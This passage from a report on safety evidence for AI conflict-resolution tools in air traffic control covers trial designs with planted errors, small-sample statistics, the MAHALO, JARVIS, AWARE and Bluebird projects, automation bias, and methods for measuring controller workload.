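| 10 to 12 | Tool stops midway | No tool | Tool gives some wrong advice | Tool works |

A balanced Latin square varies the order of conditions between controllers so that every condition appears once in each position and directly follows each of the others once. This spreads practice and fatigue evenly across the conditions, but controllers still remember what happened in earlier runs. Somebody who has just caught the tool in a mistake will probably watch it more closely in the next run.

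### Planting a mistake

A tool that makes one unsafe suggestion in 10,000 will almost certainly make none during a trial, so the team has to insert some deliberately. For example, the team could recreate the earlier error, in which the tool recommends a direct climb to flight level 380 and BAW123 then climbs at only 700 feet a minute.

The easiest remedy is to stop BAW123 at flight level 340. The controller can do this only before BAW123 reaches that level, about 5.7 minutes after it starts to climb and two and a half minutes before the two aircraft are closest. After that, the controller has to turn one of them or send BAW123 back down. The team can record whether the controller accepted the clearance, when they noticed the slow climb, whether they acted before BAW123 reached flight level 340, and how close the two aircraft came.

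Losses of separation are the most direct safety measure, but they are rare even in a simulator, so a small trial may have none in any condition. Late interventions are more common, so they are easier to compare. Time to detect a conflict is also useful if the team relates it to the time left to resolve the conflict. For example, it makes very little difference if a controller takes three minutes instead of two to notice that an aircraft is climbing slowly, but after six minutes the easiest solution is no longer available.

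The team should also make the tool fail in the middle of a busy run, once with a blank panel and once with a frozen panel that still shows suggestions from two minutes earlier. The frozen panel is harder to notice, so a trial that includes only the blank one may give too favourable a result.

It is hard to choose how often to plant errors. If the team plants them rarely enough to be realistic, it will have almost no data, but planting them more often may change how controllers behave. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire that measures how prone people are to complacency, cites research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Controllers may well be more alert when one suggestion in ten is wrong than when one in 10,000 is.

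### How much 1,440 cases can show

Suppose 12 controllers each do four runs with the tool and receive 30 suggestions a run. That gives 12 × 4 × 30 = 1,440 cases. If none ends in a loss of separation, the 3/n rule puts the true rate below about one in 480. The provider in the earlier example could tolerate one loss in 500,000 suggestions, so this bound is about a thousand times too high.

Even 0.2 per cent is too optimistic, because the rule assumes independent cases. A controller who tends to accept suggestions without checking them probably does so in all four runs. A standard correction is:

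effective number of cases = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of cases, m is the number per controller (120) and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same person. If ρ is only 0.05, the 1,440 cases are equivalent to about 207 independent cases, and the bound rises to about 1.4 per cent. If ρ is 1, so that each controller either always fails or never does, they are equivalent to only 12, and the bound is 22 per cent. The team can't estimate ρ from a trial without failures.

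Most of those suggestions would also be correct, and a correct suggestion provides no evidence about whether controllers catch errors. According to the safety case for the resolution tool, controllers accept no more than one in five unsafe suggestions. Suppose the team plants three errors in every run, 144 in all, and controllers accept 20 of them, or 14 per cent. If the responses are independent, the upper 95 per cent limit on the acceptance rate is just under 19 per cent, which supports the claim. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.1, the limit is about 21 per cent, which is too high to support it.

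The first planted error is probably the most informative, because the controller doesn't yet expect it. But each controller provides only one first error. If all 12 controllers caught theirs, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. To bring that upper limit below 20 per cent, a trial would need 14 controllers who all caught their first error.

### MAHALO: advice in the controller's own style

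The MAHALO project studied whether conflict advice should resemble what the controller would have done, and how much the tool should explain. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The researchers excluded two controllers because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

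Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand (six scenarios, each repeated six times). The researchers used these solutions to prepare personal advice, which copied that controller's habits, and group advice, which copied what the controllers tended to do as a whole. A third kind, optimised advice, came instead from a reinforcement-learning program designed to avoid losses of separation with as little detour as possible. The researchers had meant to train a neural network for each controller but had too little data, so they built the personal models from patterns they saw in each controller's solutions. The trial therefore tested personalised advice but did not show that machine learning can produce it.

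The display also had three levels of explanation. The plainest showed only a line for the advised heading. The next added a diagram of which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. The fullest also stated in text how far apart the advice was meant to keep the aircraft. Four to six weeks after the first session, each controller did 18 runs, one for each combination of advice and explanation in each of two scenarios. They could accept the advice, change the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level instead.

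The results for the kind of advice differed between the two countries. One measure was how far controllers moved the planned separation away from what the tool had proposed. In the first scenario, the averages in nautical miles were:

| Site | Personal advice | Group advice | Optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

The Italian controllers changed the optimised advice least and the Swedish controllers changed it most, although none of the pairwise differences between averages in Sweden was statistically significant. A likely reason is that "optimised" meant different things at the two sites. In Italy, the program aimed for 6.6 nautical miles in this scenario and gave its advice early. In Sweden, it aimed for 10.7 nautical miles and gave its advice after most controllers would have acted.

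Westin and colleagues suggest that the planned distance explains much of the response. To check, they split the controllers at each site into two groups by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice. In the second Italian scenario, with the fullest explanation, the closer group typically did not change the planned distance, while the farther group changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

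That result is plausible, but the wider pattern is less certain than it looks. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four combinations of site and scenario make 84 comparisons. About four would be significant by chance, and the researchers found 11, one of them in the opposite direction. The preferred distance is worth testing in another trial, but I would not base a safety argument on it yet.

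Fuller explanations had no overall effect on controllers' agreement with the advice, and any trend was towards less agreement. In the second Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with group advice as the explanation became fuller, but less with personal and optimised advice. The researchers think an explanation makes it easier for controllers to see that the tool is using a different distance from the one they would choose. They conclude that explanations should help people judge advice, and that better understanding need not mean more agreement.

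This is a good aim, but the MAHALO researchers did not test it where it matters most for safety, because they did not deliberately include wrong advice. A useful explanation would lead controllers to reject more bad advice without rejecting much more of the good. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws a bolder conclusion from the same project, that explanation isn't needed as long as the system is doing the right thing. However, the controller doesn't know beforehand whether it is.

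The set-up also made the controllers' task easier than real work. Software handled routine jobs like accepting and handing over aircraft, controllers sent clearances by datalink instead of radio, and the simulation paused after each decision so that they could fill in their ratings. According to MAHALO's *Project Deliverables*, the simulator could model wind and pilots who respond slowly, but the team left out some features to keep the experiment controlled. Simplifying the task is sensible when comparing three kinds of advice, but a provider can learn less from the results about how a controller would respond with twenty aircraft, a busy radio and ten seconds to decide.

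### JARVIS and AWARE

JARVIS, another European research project, has a conflict-resolution assistant that learns from controllers' decisions. The trials took place in March 2025 at ENAC, the French national school of civil aviation, with equipment from Airbus Defence and Space. Controllers worked under one of three conditions: with a conventional conflict tool alone, with the tool and learned advice, or with the tool and advice based on expert judgement (ENAC, 2025). This design is better than a simple comparison with and without AI because it can help show whether the benefit comes from the learned advice or from having advice at all. If controllers do equally well with both kinds of advice, the provider could use the expert-based advice and avoid the difficulty of assuring a learned model.

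In a later notice, ENAC (2025) explains that the learned part ranks solutions which the conventional tool, TESLA, has already found to be free of conflicts. This should limit the harm from a bad ranking, because every solution on the list has passed a separation check. But the check depends on the accuracy of TESLA's trajectory prediction. If TESLA predicts that BAW123 will climb faster than it actually does, the direct climb to flight level 380 could appear on the list despite a conflict, and could be ranked first if controllers often choose it.

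The JARVIS trials were small. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that eight controllers took part, all with more than ten years' experience. Software simulated the pilots and the neighbouring sectors. ENAC first described the session of 3 to 7 March as a validation, then as a dry run for a session on 24 to 28 March, with another to follow in May. It promised results by the end of 2025, but no figures on separation, or even on acceptance, seem to have been published. The trial design is good, but JARVIS has so far provided no evidence about safety.

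The assistant in AWARE, a European project led by the University of Zagreb, is meant to monitor the controller as well as the traffic. CORDIS's *ACHIEVING HUMAN-MACHINE COLLABORATION WITH ARTIFICIAL SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* describes plans to track where controllers look and how they use their workstation, infer what they intend to do, and help them if they seem to have lost track of the traffic.

Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, describe an assistant with two modes. In advisory mode, the assistant proposes a manoeuvre and the controller does everything else. They place this at EASA's level 2A, though a system that only helps the controller choose looks more like 1B. In execution mode, which is outside the definition of an advisory tool, the assistant notifies the controller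 of the manoeuvre it has planned, waits (30 seconds in the experiments) and then carries it out itself.

The conflict tool in AWARE does not use machine learning, but any tool of this kind could copy the way it checks proposed manoeuvres. It tests each one three times, assuming the aircraft starts it immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and counts it as free of conflicts only if all three versions are. In 30 seconds BAW123 covers 3.75 nautical miles, so a turn that was safe when the suggestion appeared may not be safe by the time the controller acts on it.

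The University of Zagreb reports that AWARE has run human-in-the-loop simulations and presented its main results at an open day in Iceland, but gives no figures. The most useful figure would be how often controllers stopped a bad manoeuvre in execution mode before the 30 seconds ran out.

### Watching Hawk and Falcon think

Project Bluebird used a different method, in which Procter and colleagues had controllers watch its two agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector and say aloud what they made of it. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that affected the agent's decision. With Falcon, it also showed the planned route of each of these aircraft. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance, so controllers had to infer its intentions from the list of its past actions.

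The highlighting let controllers find specific faults. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots. The faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles, and the controllers thought it was irrelevant. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk kept an aircraft on a heading when it could have returned to its own route. Falcon's full plans gave the controllers more information, but they found the plans a lot to take in.

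The controllers' trust depended on how well the agent controlled traffic. One controller described growing more negative each time the agent failed to deal early with a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust an agent that doesn't work to their standards, even if it is transparent and safe.

Having controllers think aloud suits an early stage of development because it reveals why they object, which a score of 3 out of 6 doesn't. But it provides weak evidence about live use, because the findings are preliminary, the paper doesn't give the number of controllers, and they had nothing to do except watch. Controllers with time to discuss a 12-knot difference can catch errors much more easily than those working the sector.

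### Following bad advice

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which the controller follows a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which the controller misses something because the tool didn't point it out.

In the best-known study of how controllers miss conflicts when using an advisory tool, *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection tool. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than without the tool. So a tool that helps with most conflicts can make controllers worse at detecting the ones it gets wrong, and an average over all conflicts could hide this.

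Metzger and Parasuraman simulated free flight, a proposal in which pilots choose their own routes and keep their aircraft apart, while controllers watch and step in only if necessary. A controller who issues every clearance has more reason to keep looking at each aircraft, so the effect could be smaller with an ordinary advisory tool, but there's no good reason to assume it disappears.

There is less evidence on errors of commission, in which controllers act on wrong advice. In the SafeOPS exercise, controllers acted on a false go-around prediction, but they had no way of knowing that it was false. Controllers using a resolution tool, however, can check a proposed heading against the radar display. Providers need a trial that includes deliberately bad headings and measures how many controllers issue them, but none of the recent projects has published one.

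Experience does not reliably prevent complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies that found it in experts as well as novices, and more of it when the automation was highly reliable. According to research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, aids that are right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time can be worse than no aid. A provider would never approve a tool that bad, so the risk from good tools matters more in air traffic control. As a tool improves, its errors become rarer, but controllers probably become less likely to catch each one. Whether the total risk falls depends on whether errors decline faster than controllers' ability to catch them.

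### Rejecting good advice

Under-trust is easier to find in the recent trials. ARTIMATION, a sister project of MAHALO, had 11 professional controllers and 10 students solve conflicts for an hour. The tool showed either its chosen solution alone, a map of possible solutions, or a step-by-step account of its reasoning. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that users rejected some valid solutions only because they would have solved the conflict differently. The professionals were less optimistic than the students that the displays would improve their performance. The project found explanations more useful for planning than for urgent decisions.

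Controllers in MAHALO said much the same. The project's coordinator, Stefano Bonelli, says in CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems* that they were open to using the system but less keen to accept every solution without inspecting it first. A safety case needs controllers to have that attitude, but what they say in a debriefing may not predict what they do after six months with a tool that has never failed.

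Rejecting a valid solution is not dangerous if the controller's own is as good, but the controller loses time assessing the suggestion and then working out another. This matters most when the sector is busy. One response is to make the tool imitate the controller. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that this could make the whole system less efficient. It may also have a more serious drawback for safety, because a tool that copies a controller's habits is likely to copy their mistakes. If a controller usually clears aircraft like BAW123 straight to their final level, a model personalised to them will recommend the same, and its advice will seem to confirm the decision.

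### Losing the traffic picture

Controllers say they have "the picture" when they know where each aircraft is, where it is going and what they plan to do with it. They build this picture largely by doing the work. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* lists lack of attention, loss of awareness and loss of skill as the known effects of mainly supervising a highly automated system.

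*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested how quickly 204 students in a simplified simulator resolved conflicts between aircraft that software had missed. For half of the students, the software highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths and left them to judge whether there was a conflict. For the other half, it resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups, it failed on the same 6 of 30 conflicts. The students who had only highlighting resolved those 6 faster.

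That is encouraging for advisory tools, which leave more of the work to the controller. It also fits an earlier meta-analysis, described by Griffiths and colleagues, which found that as automation does more of the task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people become less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. Results from students working with a median of eight aircraft probably show the direction of the effect in a control room, but they are a poor guide to its size.

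Trust ratings may be an unreliable measure of safety. In the same experiment, students who reported more trust than usual went on to resolve more of the missed conflicts, but in an earlier study by the same team, rising trust was associated with slower responses.

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with professional controllers. Twenty controllers at ENAC handled dense traffic for 24 minutes, and the researchers analysed data from 17 of them. For the first eight minutes, the controllers had a set of advanced tools, including one that resolved conflicts by making small changes of speed. The researchers removed the tools for the next eight minutes, then brought them back with faults. The conflict solver now marked aircraft as dealt with when they were still in conflict.

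Performance did not differ significantly between the three phases, and only 16 per cent of the controllers' worst moments came while the tools were faulty. These results do not show that such faults are harmless. Everybody had the phases in the same order, so practice may have made up for the faults. Seventeen people are also too few to reveal a moderate effect. Most importantly, the performance score combined an expert's rating, the controller's own rating and how quickly the controller answered a pop-up question every minute. Controllers could answer quickly and rate their own performance highly while two aircraft marked as safe were heading for each other.

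### What acceptance leaves out

The trials so far have mostly measured whether controllers like the advice and use it:

| Trial | People | Planted errors or faults | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHALO | 32 controllers analysed | None | Acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload, response time, change to planned distance |
| ARTIMATION | 11 controllers, 10 students | None reported | Questionnaires, observation, debriefing, body signals |
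| JARVIS | 8 controllers | None reported | Usability, reliability and trust, with no figures published |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Experienced controllers | Yes | Conflict detection, mental workload |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 204 students | Yes | Missed conflicts resolved, time taken, trust, fatigue, workload |
| Borghini and colleagues | 17 controllers analysed | Yes | Ratings, time to answer a question, brain activity |

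ENAC (2025) used questionnaires on awareness, workload and trust in its June 2025 exercises with HYPERSOLVER, a tool that assigns flights to controllers and manages conflicts. The TRUSTY project studied trust in AI among controllers of remote towers, who watch an airport through cameras (ENAC, *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project*, 2025).

Developers have good reason to measure how often controllers accept a tool's suggestions, because a tool that nobody uses has no benefits. But a high acceptance rate can mean either that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. In an invented example, one suggestion in ten is wrong. Controller A accepts 95 per cent of the good suggestions and 90 per cent of the bad ones, while Controller B accepts 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad. Their overall acceptance rates are about 95 per cent and 73 per cent, so A would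 look better in a trial that reported only acceptance, despite accepting nine times as many bad suggestions.

In MAHALO's second Swedish scenario, the optimised advice aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles of separation, and controllers tended to reduce it. A developer who wanted more acceptance would make the tool aim for less. That might be right, since 10.5 miles is more than twice the minimum and a wider turn uses more fuel. But it might also remove a margin that an aircraft would need if the wind changed, and the acceptance scores can't show whether that margin is needed.

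The options controllers have on the screen also affect the result. In the Italian trial, controllers could change the advice but could not reject it and instruct the other aircraft instead. A controller who thought the tool had picked the wrong aircraft still had to give that aircraft an instruction, which the trial recorded as a form of acceptance. The Swedish trial added a reject button, which any trial meant as safety evidence should have.

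### Is "the controller decides" a safeguard?

People who build or buy these tools often answer worries about AI by pointing out that a human makes the decision. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company makes the FAA's SMART tool, told KUNR about the tool's users: "They make the decision, they are the decider, they are the judge." Those users are traffic managers, but people often make the same argument about tools for controllers.

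A controller who can refuse a tool's suggestion can stop an error before it reaches an aircraft. A tool that acts alone lacks this safeguard. The safeguard's effectiveness depends on how often controllers refuse bad suggestions, and having the authority to refuse them doesn't guarantee that they will.

The number of conflicts missed with an advisory tool depends on how much controllers rely on it. Suppose, for illustration, that controllers without a tool miss one conflict in 1,000, and that a new tool misses one in 100. If controllers keep searching as before, and their misses are unrelated to the tool's, both will miss the same conflict only once in 100,000. If controllers rely on the tool and find only half of the conflicts it misses, both will miss one conflict in 200, which is five times the rate without the tool, even though the controller still has full authority. To match the rate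 without the tool, controllers have to find nine in ten of the conflicts it misses.

An experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman suggests that when a tool misses a conflict, controllers using it may be less likely to find that conflict than if they had no tool. A trial can test for this by giving the same controllers the same conflicts twice, once with a tool that misses them and once with no tool. If they find fewer with the tool, the provider can't use their unaided performance in the safety case.

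Controllers also need time to assess the assistant's advice. Pérez-Castán and colleagues write that AWARE's advisory mode gives controllers a solution and the reasons for it, "if workload conditions allow the controller to assess it". When the sector is too busy for that, the controller still decides, but without the assessment that was supposed to make the decision safe. This safeguard is weaker still in execution mode. The paper describes the assistant both as acting by itself after the 30 seconds and as acting if the controller accepts, so it is unclear what happens if the controller is busy and does nothing. The controller remains formally responsible, on the assumption that they are fully aware of what the assistant is about to do. A safety case would need evidence for that assumption, for instance from eye tracking during busy runs.

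Cocchioni and colleagues make the related point that it is bad for anyone to have responsibility without authority. They recommend that controllers be able to accept, alter or reject advice and work with any aircraft they like, even if they sometimes replace a better solution with a worse one. This seems a reasonable trade-off, because controllers who always follow the tool's advice get little practice at finding their own solutions, which they will have to do when the tool stops working.

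## Measuring workload

A controller can catch a bad suggestion only if they have time to assess it. In trials with working controllers, researchers therefore usually measure workload, the demand a task places on a controller relative to their capacity. The results count as safety evidence because controllers miss conflicts when they have too much to do and become inattentive when they have too little.

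### Too much and too little

In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2026), reports that one controller was working both the local control and helicopter positions in the tower. The causes it lists include the tower team's loss of awareness and poorer performance under the high workload of the combined positions. They also include too much reliance on visual separation, in which pilots watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them.

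Lower workload is not always safer, as visual separation shows. According to slides from the NTSB's board meeting in January 2026, it reduced the controllers' workload, and controllers had a motive to authorise it as early as possible. It reduced their workload by making the pilots responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, which the helicopter crew did not manage to do. An advisory tool can reduce workload in a similar way if controllers leave the search for conflicts to it.

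The evidence on quiet periods is harder to interpret. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, cite studies in which controllers made more errors at low and moderate workload than at high workload. They add that this may be because high workload is less common. If 70 errors happened in 900 quieter hours and 30 in 100 busy hours, most errors would happen in quieter hours, but the error rate would be almost four times as high in busy hours. The workload figures were also rough, because investigators with little or no training had estimated them afterwards on a vaguely defined scale.

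In one study, 20 controllers in Atlanta watched re-creations of the ten minutes before 14 real errors. They rated workload higher at the moment of the error than two minutes earlier. They were watching someone else's traffic, though, so their ratings may differ from those of the controllers who made the errors.

There is some direct evidence that underload affects behaviour. SKYbrary's *Non-compliance with ATC Procedures in low traffic periods* (2022) relays a provider's warning about several cases in which controllers did not follow procedures when traffic was light. In the experiment described in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers*, controllers supervising a highly automated system took longer to look at a new aircraft than when the automation level adapted to their vigilance. They shifted their gaze more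 often under high automation, so frequent scanning doesn't prove that a controller is taking in the traffic.

A tool can also replace one kind of work with another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller handles 15 conflicts an hour and spends 40 seconds on each, or 10 minutes in all. A resolution tool cuts the time per conflict to 25 seconds, but it makes 30 suggestions an hour and each takes 10 seconds to check. The total is now 11 minutes and 15 seconds. If the controller stops checking, the total falls to 6 minutes and 15 seconds. Not checking would look better on a workload score alone, so the trial team has to read the score together with the share of planted errors that controllers caught. Eurocontrol developed a questionnaire called AIM to assess how automation affects mental workload.

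### Asking controllers

In Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), controllers rate their workload from 1 to 5 while they work. In *Indexing Mental Workload During Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks* (Radüntz, Fürstenau and colleagues, 2020), 16 controllers and five staff of the German Aerospace Center gave ISA ratings on a touch screen every five minutes, choosing from under-utilised, relaxed, comfortable, high and excessive.

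ISA is quick, but answering still interrupts the work. *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996) reports that people did worse at a tracking task when they had to give ratings, whether by voice or by hand. Another method, SWAT, requires ratings of time pressure, mental effort and stress. According to *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)*, a 1995 Eurocontrol comparison found that it disrupted controllers more than ISA did. *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* describes regular use in simulators but none in field trials.

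People fill in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) after the run, so it does not interrupt them. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare the six scales in pairs, choosing the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale is weighted by how many times it was chosen. There are 15 pairs, so the weights add up to 15. Many air traffic researchers skip the weighting and use the plain average of the six ratings, known as the raw score.

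The two versions can give quite different results. Here is an invented set of answers, with each scale running from 0 to 100 and a high performance rating meaning that the run went badly:

| Scale | Rating | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The raw score is 45 and the weighted score is about 63, so a provider can't compare a raw score from one trial with a weighted score from another. Neither score has a universal threshold that marks the point where workload exceeds human capacity (*Synthetic TLX*, 2026).

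Ratings given afterwards also depend on memory, and people may give the answer they think the researchers expect. Radüntz, Mühlhausen and colleagues (2020) list both problems in *Cardiovascular Biomarkers' Inherent Timescales in Mental Workload Assessment*, and add that questions asked during a dull task can make people more alert. In a trial of a new tool, controllers know which runs include it, so those who like the tool may rate their workload lower for that reason alone.

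### Secondary tasks, radio time and inputs

Researchers can estimate a controller's spare capacity by adding a small secondary task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main job is taking up most of the controller's attention. However, the extra task adds to the workload, and some controllers will ignore it sooner than others. Researchers can also estimate spare capacity without a separate task by timing how long a controller takes to answer a workload question.

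Radio time can be used to measure workload without giving the controller an extra task. If 20 aircraft an hour each need six exchanges of 10 seconds, the frequency is busy for a third of the hour. But a quiet frequency does not always mean an easy sector, because a controller may be silent while working out a difficult conflict or may be sending clearances by datalink.

Keystrokes and mouse clicks are easy to record, but they are a poor way to compare workload with and without a tool. If a controller accepts a suggested heading with one click instead of entering it by hand, the count falls even if the decision took just as much thought.

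### Eyes, heart and brain

Pupils tend to widen and people tend to blink less when they concentrate. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues tested this on 24 students in six simulated traffic scenarios (*Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, 2025). With twelve aircraft instead of six, the students rated their workload higher, blinked less and had larger pupils. More complex airspace also raised their ratings but did not change their pupil size.

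Average pupil diameter was only slightly larger in heavy traffic (3.44 millimetres) than in light traffic (3.41), while the differences between students were about ten times as large. Eye tracking is therefore useful only if researchers compare each person with their own baseline. Pupils also respond to light, so researchers have to keep the lighting constant. Navia and colleagues did this, but it would be difficult in a tower.

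Eye tracking can also help explain why someone missed a conflict. In the easier of two conflicts that Navia and colleagues examined, the students who failed spent less time looking at the aircraft and did not intervene. In the harder one, which involved three aircraft, those who failed looked for a long time but did not do enough. A tool that only warned when a controller had not looked at an aircraft would help with the first problem but not the second.

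Heart rate tends to rise with workload, and heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, tends to fall. Both also respond to other things, such as movement and emotion. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of experiments with a standard multitasking test, concludes that variability distinguishes work from rest better than it distinguishes harder work from easier work. One common way of analysing variability needs at least five minutes of clean recording.

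Heart-rate limits from other jobs are not much use either. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* describes a scale based on machine workers, in which 70 to 100 beats a minute means low workload. A controller sitting at a screen could stay in that range through a very difficult hour.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp. As mental workload rises, waves of 4 to 8 cycles a second usually get stronger, particularly at the front of the head, and waves of 8 to 12 get weaker, particularly towards the back. Radüntz and colleagues fed both into a classifier that labels each second of recording as low, moderate or high workload. They had trained it on 54 other people doing laboratory tasks and did not retrain it for the controllers.

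The index gave similar results in runs with similar traffic. It differed significantly between traffic levels only for people whose own ISA ratings varied. Perhaps the work did not get much harder for the others, in which case both measures are right. Cleaning the recordings also took a lot of manual work, which is possible in a laboratory but not during a shift. The researchers used software to split each recording into 25 components, and on average rejected 16 of them by hand as eye movements, muscle activity or other interference.

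Some newer results look much better. *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors* (Li, Zhu and Shao, 2024) reports an accuracy of at least 98.6 per cent for every participant. Before relying on such a figure, a provider should check whether the classifier was tested on people and days outside its training data, because accuracy usually falls in both cases.

A mistake in measuring workload would matter more if the measurement controlled the tool. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* describes aids that switch on and off according to the controller's EEG, including one that shows only critical alerts when workload is high. A wrong reading could hide an alert, so the provider would have to include the EEG system in its hazard analysis.

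### Scoring the traffic

A complexity score estimates workload from the traffic, so the controller doesn't have to answer questions or wear sensors. COMETA, a model from the Spanish research centre CRIDA, adds up the demands of crossing routes, aircraft away from standard routes, climbs and descents, and conflicts. A provider can calculate such a score in advance and use it to decide when to split a sector.

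In a trial, a traffic-based score is most useful for checking that the scenarios with and without the tool are equally difficult. It can't measure how much effort the tool saves, because identical traffic gets an identical score however hard the controller works. A version that takes account of the controller's actions would show that a conflict had been resolved early, but not how much thought that took.

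### When the measures disagree

Ibáñez-Gijón, Travieso and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of COMETA model of mental workload in air traffic control*, compared several measures in one experiment. They had 24 students with no air traffic experience control six or twelve aircraft in three kinds of airspace. These were some of the correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none:

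| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ISA and NASA-TLX | 0.75 |
| COMETA and ISA | 0.50 |
| COMETA and NASA-TLX | 0.46 |
| Mouse clicks and NASA-TLX | 0.18 |
| Mouse clicks and ISA | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.50 means one measure accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. The two questionnaires correlate most strongly, possibly in part because the same people answered both. The students also wore wristbands that recorded heart rate and sweating. None of these measures changed significantly with the traffic or the airspace, which the researchers attribute to the wristbands.

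Timing explains some disagreements. In the German simulations, a pilot sometimes asked for priority because of a sick passenger. Radüntz and colleagues found that heart rate responded in the first three minutes after the request, while two measures of heart rate variability responded only several minutes later. Researchers who looked at only the first three minutes would have concluded that heart rate was the only measure that worked.

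Experienced controllers can also show a mismatch between reported workload and heart rate variability. In *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident*, Hagl, Hunger and colleagues (2026) had 17 controllers at Maastricht work simulated sectors, including some for which they had no licence endorsement. A planning tool had classed each unfamiliar sector as one the controller was "able" or "not able" to handle. The controllers rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they agreed that they had to work hard mentally. The average rating was 2.79 on their usual sectors, 3.47 on the "able" sectors and 4.06 on the "not able" ones, but their heart rate variability hardly changed.

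When heart data and questionnaires disagree, both may be correct, because hard mental work doesn't always cause stress. It would therefore be wrong to choose the heart data because they seem more objective. Matthews (2019) discusses the possibility that questionnaires measure how people see themselves, which may be only loosely related to what the brain is doing. Another approach is to ignore theory and use whichever measure best predicts performance. This is close to what a safety case needs, because the provider mainly wants to know whether controllers will miss conflicts.

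Performance can't entirely replace the other measures, however, because controllers often keep it steady by working harder. Two controllers may both resolve every conflict, one with plenty of time to spare and the other only just coping, but the second is more likely to struggle when something unexpected happens.

The trial team should choose its main measure before it sees any results, because if it tests several, one may well show a significant change by chance.

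### A test for "no worse"

Suppose 16 controllers work matched scenarios with and without a resolution tool, and fill in the NASA-TLX after each. On the 100-point scale, their scores are on average 3 points lower with the tool. The changes differ between controllers, with a standard deviation of 12. The uncertainty in the average is then:

- Standard error: 12 / √16 = 3
- 95 per cent interval: −3 ± (2.13 × 3), or about −9.4 to +3.4

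The figure 2.13 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the small number of controllers. The interval includes zero, so the trial does not show that workload fell. If the average and the spread stayed the same, the team would need about 64 controllers to show a fall.

The provider may only have to show that the tool doesn't make the work much harder, not that it reduces workload. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If the provider decided before the trial that a rise of up to 5 points would be acceptable, the result passes, because the top of the interval is 3.4. The provider can then claim that the tool doesn't raise average workload by more than 5 points in the conditions of the trial.

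The team has to fix the 5-point margin beforehand, because otherwise it could choose a margin that lets almost any result pass. If the interval had reached 6.8, somebody could have argued that a reasonable limit was 7. The team also has to justify the margin, which it could do by running the sector without the tool and adding aircraft. If two more aircraft raise the score by 10 points, a 5-point margin is equivalent to one more aircraft, and the provider can ask whether controllers handle that safely.

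A finding of "no significant change" is weak evidence that workload is acceptable. Hagl and colleagues defined acceptable workload partly as the absence of a significant change in heart rate variability, which tends to fall under stress. Their interval for the "able" sectors runs from about 16 per cent lower than usual to 6 per cent higher, so the controllers could have been noticeably more stressed. Their other criterion was an average rating on the favourable side of the scale. They report that even the "not able" sectors stayed within acceptable limits, although the average rating for hard mental work was 4.06, on the unfavourable side of the 3.5 midpoint.

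A rule based on "no significant change" is also easier to pass with a small trial. With four controllers instead of 16, the interval in the invented trial would run from about −22 to +16. That result would pass as no significant change but fail the 5-point test.

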